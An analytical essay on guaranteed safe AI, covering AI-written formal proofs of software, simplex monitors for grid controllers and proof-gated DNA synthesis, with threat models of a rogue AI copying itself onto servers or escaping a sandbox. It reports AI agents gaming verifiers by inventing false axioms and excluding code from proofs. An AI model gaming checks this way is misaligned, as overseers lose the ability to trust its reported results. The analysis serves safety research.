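HACMS ruled physical attacks out of scope and assumed that the hardware was correct, and an attacker with a jammer could still have blocked the radio. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore overstates the result in saying that HACMS established the feasibility of eliminating all exploitable bugs. The result was narrower, covering the software of a few vehicles and mostly remote attackers. One red team's failure in six weeks is only modest evidence by itself. The theorem about the partitions is stronger evidence because it covers attacks that the red team didn't think of.

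### Why defence is easier to specify than harmlessness

One participant in the debate over guaranteed safe AI, who is enthusiastic about proved code, used a database example to show its limits. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows a buffer, or that it never drives two motors in opposite directions at the same time. Proving that the program meets a complete description of its behaviour is harder, but similar in kind. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in a MySQL 5.1.32 server, an old version of a popular database, somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including the bugs nobody knows about. The simple alternative is to forbid the program to affect anything, which would make it useless.

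A proof of defence concerns one known program and all its possible inputs. Any attack over the network reaches the program as a sequence of bytes, so a proof that covers every input covers attacks nobody has thought of. A proof of harmlessness would have to account for every other system in the world, and would also need a definition of harm. The specification claim is therefore right about harmlessness but wrong about defence, at least where people can write down what a program is supposed to do.

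In the database example, if the owner had a proof that the MySQL server meets its specification whatever requests it receives, nobody would need to prove anything about the programs that contact it. Verified software is appealing as a protection against rogue AI largely because nobody has to predict what the AI will want. But each server is protected only if its owner adopts verified software, and that includes the owners of forgotten machines running old databases.

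No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, as critics sometimes object, but engineers don't need one because they can design their own programs so that the proofs are feasible. Fisher and colleagues recommended this in 2017 and warned against trying to verify existing code. If that warning still held, it would be a serious obstacle, because most of the code that attackers exploit already exists.

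### How far AI has cut the cost

For years AI made little difference to software verification. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove a typical theorem from the seL4 project after about a minute of reasoning. That is a weak test because it covers only one theorem and allows so little time, but results from later in 2026 are much better.

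Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They had an ordinary coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new proofs. It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time and without expert help. The model may have seen some of the original proofs in training, but the new proofs were different except in trivial one-line cases, and the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. People had already written the statements of the lemmas, so the experiment measured only the ability to find proofs.

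Two researchers at MIT went further and verified an operating system kernel that was not designed for verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes their work on xv6, a small teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. AI agents wrote the proofs. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the underlying framework, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rent of some cloud machines. If both researchers did nothing else in those days, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the eleven person-years spent on the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once, devices that write directly to memory, and power cuts, none of which the seL4 proof handles in the same detail. Unlike the seL4 team,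 Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not shown that one program can't spy on another.

Their theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. It also shows that the kernel stays safe when the user runs any unverified program inside a sandbox, whatever that program does.

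The development has 1.6 million lines, but nobody has to read the proofs because a small program checks them. People do have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which come to about 4,600 lines, plus the official model of the RISC-V processor, which has about 21,000. The two researchers also had to guide the work, typing 6,058 prompts that total about 160,000 words. Most were short orders to finish a proof, but in some they chose which abstraction to use.

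The cost of verifying cryptographic code has fallen similarly. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used an AI system to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. The library's developers report that three people spent five months verifying it. The AI system produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because people gave the system the specifications of the library's public functions and a set of trusted facts, while the developers had to come up with both themselves.

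In both projects, people had written the program, and it changed only through repairs and small adjustments to xv6. This avoids a problem with the theorem-proving oracle, which could again hide things if people let it write the program as well. Because a proof never runs on the machine it protects, an untrusted AI could refuse to find one but could not use it to plant a back door.

Results are less consistent when the AI writes both program and proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 codebases with specifications that people had written or checked, and 90 minutes for each. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 codebases. It mostly failed on properties that depend on many parts of a program at once. The unproved 13% matters for security because an attacker needs only one flaw, and it may lie there. More capable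 models than GPT-5.5 have since come out. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51% success rate on proofs within larger Rust codebases, and 23 newly verified functions in a real operating system's memory manager.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the largest collection, 77,700 lines of proved software written almost entirely by AI agents at the German security company secunet. It includes encryption, a client for private messaging and the code for secure network connections. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, in which one encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision and a junior developer had needed about six weeks. For most of the collection, the proofs show that the program won't crash, overflow or read memory it shouldn't, but not that it computes the right thing.

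The agents ran on commercial models sold for everyday programming, so the claim that protection requires more powerful AI doesn't apply to proving programs correct.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that repeats, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Both are easy to specify, but only the user can say which is right, so a program can provably meet the wrong specification.

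Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering a correct answer and testing whether the specification rejected the altered version. Another tool looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. However, the functions were short, and users may not know the right output for a network protocol.

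A high success rate for verification can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) re-created an existing method for generating verified code and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard set of tasks. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. About 95% stated no condition on the result, so the verifier had checked other things, such as whether the program always finishes. This was not cheating, because the method did not require more. Even in a stricter system, where every proof had to refer to a specification, between 11% and 15% of the verified Rust programs failed hidden tests.

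Philipp found the same kind of error in security code. An agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and swapped two fields in the formula that produces the encryption keys. The verifier accepted the code because nobody had specified the formula. The mistake surfaced when the first encrypted message exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, came out wrong. In another program, a routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and published test values exposed the error. Tests caught both errors because they stopped the software from working. If a specification omits something that only an attacker would notice, the software still works and such tests miss the problem. For example, a program can compute the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. A proof about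 the program's outputs won't reveal that, so Philipp had to measure the timing with separate tools.

The AI may also break the rules or find ways around them. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported closing 97.1% of the open proofs. An audit then found that eleven of them relied on axioms the agent had made up, ten of which were false, and that five more broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt had forbidden both. Only the rule against changing the specification was enforced by a program, and it held through all 451 rounds. The team now has programs enforce the other rules too. Philipp's agent at first declared unproved facts to be assumptions. When a rule forbade that, it excluded code from the proof in many places.

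This behaviour fits the advocates' view that people should trust the gatekeeper and not the AI. It also means that the gatekeeper must check each step of a proof and compare the proof's axioms, specification and scope with versions that the AI could not edit.

### Flaws around the proved part

CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the source program says. John Regehr, who studies programming languages, tested various C compilers with random programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not yet cover and in the description of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the proved part revealed none of the errors that Regehr's tool had found in every other compiler. The result supports the advocates' claims about what a proof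 can do, but it also shows both developers and attackers where to look for the remaining mistakes.

Descriptions of hardware are a recurring weakness in these proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which the whole xv6 proof relies on. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model with an emulator and two real processor designs, and found 35 differences, many of them harmless. But their model had wrongly assumed that the disk always carries out requests in order and that all cores always see changes to memory in the same order. They corrected both assumptions and repaired the proofs. Tests of this kind can't show that no difference remains, and even a perfect model would not help against a chip with a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door. Verified hardware is meant to close this gap between the model and the chip.

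Fisher and colleagues list weak passwords, careless or malicious users, and badly configured systems among the problems that a proof about code does not address. An employee who gives a password to a convincing caller, for example, lets the attacker in by a route that the specification allows.

### Whether proof can outrun the flaws

In 2026 AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted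 217 flaws there marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed.

These figures are less alarming than they look. Most of the flaws were presumably there before anyone recorded them, and defenders can fix the ones they find before attackers do. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be around 1,400 of the 100,000. The figures do suggest that the bottleneck is now repairing flaws rather than finding them, since someone has to understand each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else.

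Proof can help with that last step. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found eleven bugs in xv6, most of them in the kernel. One could make the system lose track of a file's storage if two programs created and deleted files at just the wrong moment. They had a fix but weren't confident in it because it worked differently from the rest of the file system. They added it to the official version after the proof succeeded with the fix in place. Keeping the proof up to date usually took little work. They updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, although the longest took twelve hours.

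xv6 and curve25519-dalek also show that the 2017 warning against verifying existing code no longer holds for small programs. Large ones are another matter. At the pace of the xv6 project, about 65 lines a day, a million lines would take 42 years, and Linux has tens of millions. The calculation is too pessimistic, since the researchers spent part of their 102 days on a framework that others can reuse, and many agents can work in parallel. It may also be too optimistic, because large programs have more parts that depend on one another, which is where the agents in *Vero* failed. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system. She is betting that AI will change this, and the British research programme she directs now puts cybersecurity first.

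Owners of old software can spend less by leaving most of it unproved and putting a verified barrier around it, as HACMS did with Linux. An attacker who exploits a flaw inside the barrier then can't reach anything outside it. This works well for a helicopter, which can fly without its camera application. It helps a hospital less if patient records are stored in the old application, because an attacker who takes over the application gets the records.

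Ordinary methods may also achieve much of what proof would. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports on a campaign to verify the core code of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The campaign found errors in documentation and safety annotations but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. The paper takes this as a sign that Rust's existing tests work, and presents the guarantee as the main value of the proofs. The result is a reason for someone with a limited budget to move old code to a safer language first and save full proofs for the parts on which everything else depends.

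Proof can probably eliminate exploitable flaws in kernels, cryptographic libraries and other small components that many systems share before attackers use them. There is no sign of this yet for the large body of old business software.

### An end to the contest between attackers and defenders

Ammann is more hopeful, arguing in her reply to critics that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software "could plausibly allow us to exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". Her reasoning is sound for a single component. Once somebody has proved that no input makes a program read outside its memory, no attacker can find such an input, however intelligent or persistent. Patches don't give this assurance, because each removes one flaw and leaves an unknown number of others.

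"Entirely" is too strong, though. Every failure in or around verified software described here lay in the specification, in an assumption, or in a part that nobody had proved. Attackers would turn to those places, and to chips and people. But they would have fewer openings, and defenders would know better where those openings are, which would still be a large improvement on 2026.

Software proved free of exploitable flaws can protect a particular target if the owner adopts it, but it can keep a rogue AI from acquiring computers only if nearly everyone does. Suppose the AI can reach a million servers, and the owners of 99% of them remove every exploitable flaw. A water company among the 99% gets the full benefit whatever the others do. But 10,000 vulnerable servers remain, more than enough for an AI that needs only a hundred computers on which to copy itself.

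Verified software does even less to prevent such an AI from coming into existence. It could make a dangerous model harder to steal from the company that trained it, so fewer groups would have one. A careful developer could also run a new model inside a partition like the red team's, which would prevent it from escaping through flaws in the kernel, but not through the people who talk to it. Both measures depend on the developer choosing to take them. A rival can train a dangerous AI on its own computers without breaking into anything, so proofs about other people's software wouldn't prevent that.

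## AI control of a power grid with a verified fallback

A proof about a program can cover every message an attacker might send, because only bytes reach the program. Power grids are harder to cover because they depend on things nobody can list completely, such as the weather, the age of each transformer and when people cook. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI still count grids among their best cases. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that AI could balance supply and demand more efficiently than today's control rooms and react to faults within milliseconds, but that test results alone can't justify putting it in charge. He cites the blackout of April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, in which at least eight people died. Investigators had not settled its cause when he wrote, so the blackout is better evidence of the harm a grid failure can do than of what AI would have prevented.

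### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they can't verify. An AI runs the system while a much simpler backup controller stands by, and a monitor selects which one to use at every step. Proving that the system stays safe requires a model of how it changes and a definition of its safe states, but no assumptions about the AI.

Suppose a transmission line overheats if it carries more than 1,000 megawatts (MW). Every minute an AI raises or lowers the flow, and the model gives the effect of each command. The backup can only bring the flow down to 800 MW and hold it there. It needs a minute to take effect, during which the flow may climb by up to 50 MW, so it can prevent overheating only if the flow is 950 MW or less when it takes over. The monitor therefore allows a command only if the flow will be 950 MW or less at the end of the minute. If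 the flow is 940 MW and the AI tries to add 30 MW, the monitor blocks the command and switches to the backup, which will succeed because the flow is still 940 MW.

The monitor checks that the backup could still take over one minute ahead, so it never has to predict what the AI will do in an hour. Somebody must also prove that the backup, starting from any flow up to 950 MW, keeps the line safe indefinitely. That is a long-term claim, but it concerns a simple controller and has to be proved only once. Together, the check and the proof cover unlimited time, because every approved command leaves the line in a state from which the backup works, and the next minute starts from that state.

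*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local network that can run with or without the main grid. The microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The AI was a neural network that controlled the voltage from the solar panels, and the backup was a conventional voltage controller.

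The researchers computed a barrier certificate to find the states from which the backup could recover. A barrier certificate is a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. While the backup is in charge, *h* can fall only at a rate that shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero, so a system that starts with *h* above zero never becomes unsafe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor estimates what *h* will be after the AI's next command and subtracts the largest error the estimate could contain. The backup takes over if the result is not above zero, or if the state is too close to the edge of the range in which the error bound is valid.

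The safety specification required the voltage to stay within 3% of its target. The AI settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the set-up, while the backup took 102 to 116. The monitor never intervened in these ordinary runs. When the team substituted a controller that kept pushing the voltage up, the monitor switched to the backup about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The team also searched for states in which slightly altered inputs would make the AI fail, and found 19 across three set-ups. All 19 led to a violation when the AI ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place. The specification ruled out almost nothing useful in this test, but the test involved only one voltage in a network with three power sources, which is much simpler than a national grid.

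### Backup plans that nobody has to trust

Engineers can't always prove a backup safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by having the monitor check plans while the system runs. The AI proposes a command. A second controller, which may also be faulty, extends the command into a complete plan that ends in a state where the system can stay indefinitely. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

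The safety proof is a few lines long. The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available, however badly both controllers behave. In one test, three simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards each other under collision-avoidance software that let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. In a test with four aircraft, the original software was also safe, but it caused much wider detours than the monitor did.

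*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this design as an answer to people who think guarantees will only ever cover short periods. In Ammann's account, the AI's own commands need checking over as few as two time steps. That is correct, but the stored backup plan must be safe indefinitely, and the monitor must verify this each time it accepts a new plan. An aircraft can circle and a car can pull over, but a grid has no comparable fallback. Switching it off would cause a blackout, and repeating one fixed command would soon fail as demand changed. The backup therefore has to respond to demand, and the proof has to cover every way demand might change.

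A monitor without such a backup is much weaker. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a one-step check in front of AI controllers in a grid simulator. If the simulator predicted that a command would overload a line, the check replaced it with no action. After a forced line failure on a small grid, an unchecked AI lasted an average of 50 steps out of 200. The check raised this to 158, but the worst line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. One likely reason is that a command can look fine one step ahead but leave only bad options afterwards, and nobody had proved that doing nothing was safe. With the check, an AI that chose among broader strategies lasted all 200 steps. On a larger grid, the unchecked AI survived every run, so the check added little. These are weak results from one author, in a paper that still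 contains drafting notes, but the failures are what one would expect from the theory.

### Models that are vague but true

All these guarantees concern a model. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, considers this a fundamental limit. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but had proved nothing about the physical landing or about a short circuit or defective transistor in its computer. Dickson concludes that success with software is little evidence that anyone can prove things about physical systems. He adds that a useful proof would also need detailed and complete data on the system's starting state.

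Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a sound over-approximation can be vague and still true. If the model is only used to show that a flow will stay below a certain value, nobody needs complete data on the starting state. How useful this is in practice depends on how much is lost by being vague.

Suppose a line can carry at most 1,000 MW, and the actual flow may exceed the planned flow by a bounded percentage. If the bound is 3%, 1.03 times the planned flow must not exceed 1,000 MW, so the largest safe plan is just under 971 MW. Suppose also that any electricity the line can't carry has to come from a local power station that charges £50 more per megawatt-hour.

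| Actual flow may exceed the plan by | Largest safe plan | Capacity left unused | Extra cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 971 MW | 29 MW | about £1,500 |
| 8% | 926 MW | 74 MW | about £3,700 |
| 60% | 625 MW | 375 MW | £18,750 |

The line is equally safe in all three cases, provided the bound is true. The cases differ in how much the guarantee restricts use of the line, which depends on how well people understand the domain. The physics of power lines is well established, and the habits of a million households largely average out, so a bound of a few per cent may be realistic. A line that serves a single steelworks, whose owner may start a furnace without warning, could need a bound of about 60%. Ammann limits the approach to well-understood domains for much the same reason. Dickson's objection therefore explains why the guarantee will be very restrictive in domains that science understands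 poorly, but it doesn't make a guarantee impossible.

The bound may also be false. If the operator assumes an error of at most 3% and the flow exceeds the plan by 8%, the line carries about 1,049 MW. Ammann proposes continually comparing measurements with the model's predictions and switching to a more cautious mode when they disagree. Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but monitoring could detect when real play departs from it.

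This helps most when problems develop slowly. A power line takes time to overheat, but some voltage failures spread through a grid within seconds. Another difficulty, which Ammann doesn't discuss, is that once measurements show the model is wrong, any proof about the backup that relies on the same model is no longer justified. The backup should therefore rest on weaker assumptions than normal operation does. For example, its proof might allow for a 60% error, while the plan for normal operation allows for 3%.

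Damare and colleagues' microgrid is a small example of the problem. They computed the barrier certificate from a simplified set of equations and then tested it in a more detailed simulator. The voltages in the two differed by at most 0.21%, which is small compared with the 3% the specification allowed. But they did not account for this difference in the proof, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover the simulator or a real microgrid. They left uncertainty in the dynamics to future work.

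### The price of caution in recent studies

Dalrymple explains that grid operators keep spare power stations running at part load and waste renewable energy because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. An AI with a good model of the grid and a safety proof might be less conservative than operators are now, whereas the critics' image of foam-wrapped scissors suggests it would be more so.

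The controllers tested in 2025 and 2026 don't yet show this. Most learn to avoid violations through penalties, with no proof that they will. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a grid with 54 generators and 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. An AI trained only to cut costs ran the grid for £1.58 million a day but overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations. Another, trained with penalties for violations, ran it for £3.50 million a day and still overloaded lines in 6%. With the lines' ratings cut to 85% of normal, the second AI overloaded them in 16%.

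The £1.58 million plan regularly overloaded lines, so no operator could use it, and comparing it with the penalised AI's £3.50 million plan exaggerates the cost of caution. A better comparison is with keeping every generator switched on, which cost £4.34 million. The penalised AI's plan cost about a fifth less than that, but it had no safety guarantee.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, explain that researchers prefer penalties to strict limits because strict limits leave a learning AI little room to explore, especially early in training. They had a language model suggest safer ways to switch lines, checked the suggestions in a simulator, and added them to the training data. Violations became rarer on grids of 36 and 118 buses but remained possible.

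The strongest guarantees come from the Technical University of Denmark. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to estimate the cheapest acceptable settings for a grid, much faster than the usual optimisation. Their verifier passes whole ranges of demand through the network, instead of single values, to calculate an upper bound on how far any voltage, line or generator could go outside its permitted range. They then trained the network to reduce this worst case. They obtained these guarantees for all the operating limits on grids of up to 793 buses, with little loss of accuracy.

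A certificate of this kind proves safety only if the worst case is zero. If the certified maximum overload is 2%, an overload of 1% may still happen. The operator could compensate by training the network against stricter limits, but this would make it more conservative.

The two designs in the Danish work also trade off ease of verification against accuracy. In one, the network chooses settings for the generators and a standard solver works out the rest. Supply then matches demand exactly, but the usual verification methods either become very slow or can't handle the solver's repeated calculations. In the other, the network predicts all the voltages directly. This is easier to verify, but the voltages may correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole system. Dickson's gap between model and world therefore exists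 even before anyone connects the network to a real grid.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the programme that Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs, chose grids as one of its test cases. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) argued that guarantees add economic value beyond what ordinary AI already provides. One project it funds, SAGEflex at Oxford, wants AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such AI. The project aims to make operators confident enough to adopt it (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*).

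The project's main result so far is a training method, described in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), that gives each device its own neural network, which acts on local measurements without communicating with the others. During training, the networks learn to respect the grid's limits from a model of the power flow. A second result is that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power their chips draw. The project's page doesn't describe either result as formally verified, and it still lists linking the software to ARIA's gatekeeper as an objective. So far, SAGEflex is evidence that operators want guarantees, but not that anyone can supply them for millions of devices.

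### What a steadier grid does about dangerous AI

The economic case is plausible. Saving 5% of Britain's balancing costs would be worth at least £150 million a year, more than twice the programme's £59 million budget, and would refute the view that ARIA disputed. But the critics in this dispute would mostly accept that safe AI can make money. They doubt that it can protect anyone from unsafe AI.

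Part of the protection only offsets a risk that AI control creates. If an AI running the grid turns hostile or somebody takes it over, the monitor stops it from giving commands that would cause a blackout, but a grid without an AI controller doesn't have that risk. The verified fallback is valuable because it makes it reasonable to use AI there, but it adds resilience only if the whole system withstands disruptions better than today's grid does.

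The guarantee would probably hold during storms, transformer failures and sudden losses of generation, and during some sabotage, which has the same physical effects as these accidents. But the small error bounds that make a guarantee affordable depend on millions of households acting independently, and a deliberate attack can violate that assumption. An attacker who controlled 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each could switch on 700 MW at once. A 3% bound drawn from years of ordinary demand would then be false, and the proof would no longer apply. The operator can plan for such an attack by using a much looser bound and paying for it every day, or can rely on someone else to keep attackers out of the chargers, which would take verified software. SAGEflex's devices are the same kind of equipment, so its guarantee would have to cover hostile coordination as well as bad weather.

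Adoption is easier than it is for software, because a country has only one or a few operators of its main transmission grid, and each can install a monitor without waiting for the owners of a million servers. The power claim doesn't apply to the controller, which doesn't need to be powerful. The microgrid's neural network had four hidden layers of 128 units and took about two hours to train. More capable AI would be useful mainly for writing the models and proofs. In Dalrymple's plan, a frontier AI produces both the narrow controller and its proof.

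Securing the grid this way doesn't make it harder to build a dangerous AI. Ammann's argument for its strategic importance is indirect. She thinks societies with secure infrastructure will be better able to cooperate and keep their bearings while AI transforms the world. That seems right, since a government dealing with a week-long blackout has little attention for anything else. But a rogue AI that can't bring down the grid can still try to cause harm in other ways. A company training a dangerous model would also benefit from a more efficient and reliable grid, which powers its data centres.

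## DNA synthesis machines that refuse dangerous sequences

A DNA synthesis machine takes a text file of the letters A, C, G and T and builds the DNA molecule it describes. Researchers use these machines, or order from companies that run them, to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. The same machines could make parts of a pathogen, so people who fear AI-assisted biological attacks want them to refuse dangerous jobs. But nobody can yet specify in advance which sequences are dangerous, the way engineers can for the states of a power line, because the letters alone often don't show what the molecule will do in a living body. Whether a machine could require proof that a job is safe has become the most disputed case in the debate over guaranteed safe AI.

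### What the advocates proposed

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, consider a terrorist group that uses advanced AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. They argue that proofs could stop the attack at every stage. The AI would only produce designs that are provably safe for humans, the drones would need a proof of safety to fly, and "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety".

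A year later Dalrymple and colleagues sketched the same idea with their three components. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The safety specification requires the system to reject any sequence that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. An AI "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The paper orders its projects from near-term to very ambitious, and places this one between rewriting old software without bugs and stabilising the climate.

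The specification is much broader than a power line's because it depends on what anyone might ever make with the molecule. Its two halves can also conflict. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 carry instructions for a version of the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. If a sequence is useful to both a vaccine developer and an attacker, no rule about the sequence alone can allow the first use and prevent the second.

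### Simulating a body, or moving the problem

Dickson objects that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. The most advanced simulation he found, from 2022, covered a single cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. The researchers had chosen a "minimal" cell, much simpler than a human one, to make the problem manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if every cell were that simple, and computation grew only in proportion to the number of cells and the length of time simulated, simulating one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation, a factor far larger than any improvement since 2022.

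Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, has a more general objection. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the three-part framework moves the safety problem instead of solving it, because people who distrusted the AI now have to be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". About 40% of the RNA in humans is unidentified, he points out, and researchers recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. The calculations would also need quantum chemistry.

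Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if it makes the problem easier for people to check. That was true of the xv6 kernel, where people have to read the definitions but not the far longer proof. For DNA, nearly all the difficulty would move to the world model, so Hatfield-Dodds is right about the example as the 2024 paper states it. His thousand years is a figure of speech, and AI may greatly shorten the wait, but nobody will find out what an unknown RNA does in the gut by reasoning alone.

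Both objections assume that someone or something has to judge what a sequence does in the body. The advocates have given three replies, each requiring less of that judgement than the one before.

### Ruling out entry into human cells

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that Dickson asks for more precision than a guarantee needs. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible simulation, but showing that a virus can't infect people may take far less, because a virus must enter a cell before it can multiply. Ammann would model every pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, each within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. With 20 viral proteins and, say, 5,000 human ones, that means 100,000 small models. If no viral protein can bring about entry, the virus can't infect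 a human.

The test is a sound over-approximation, like the loose error bounds for a power line, so it also forbids harmless work. Ammann concedes that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use altered viruses to carry a gene into a patient's cells. She then extends the test from whole viruses to fragments of DNA. Machines would flag a fragment if its product binds strongly to proteins on human cells, which would also catch many useful drugs.

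A second step would recover some of the lost work. For each flagged protein, researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises it, and machines would refuse only the fragments for which no antibody can work. Clinics could make the stored antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would search environmental samples for the flagged sequences. The coronavirus spike would presumably pass, since researchers already have antibodies against it.

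However, the second step allows a machine to build something that can enter human cells, as long as a remedy exists. Public safety then depends on the monitoring network detecting an outbreak and on clinics having the antibody in time, and a theorem about binding can't prove that either will happen.

The first step also has gaps. It covers only viruses, whereas the 2024 specification includes toxins and anything else that damages health. It needs a proved limit on what each pair of proteins can do, but programs that predict how proteins interact give only estimates. A model that is right 99% of the time is not a sound over-approximation, because the dangerous case may be in the other 1%.

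Ammann says the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration. It answers Dickson well because it shows that a guarantee doesn't require simulating a body. It is a weaker answer to Hatfield-Dodds, since nobody yet has a model of protein interactions that could support the proof.

### Sequences that carry a signature

Omohundro replies to Dickson that he had something much simpler in mind. He suggests that a machine should build only sequences that a governing body has signed. He agrees that nobody can reliably tell from a sequence whether it is harmful, but thinks it is "completely insane" to respond by selling machines that will build anything. Committees already have to approve risky work in high-security laboratories, and he wants at least that much control over machines on the open market.

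A digital signature is a number that the governing body computes from the sequence and a secret key. The machine holds a matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes a single letter of the sequence, the check fails. The specification can therefore be one sentence: the machine builds a sequence only if its signature is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this kind of arrangement a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that checks a formal rule before allowing a physical action. On this reading, the "proof of safety" shows only that the machine obeys its rule, not that the DNA is harmless. But the critics had good reason to see a stronger claim in the 2023 paper, because Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote there that design AIs would produce only what is provably safe for humans.

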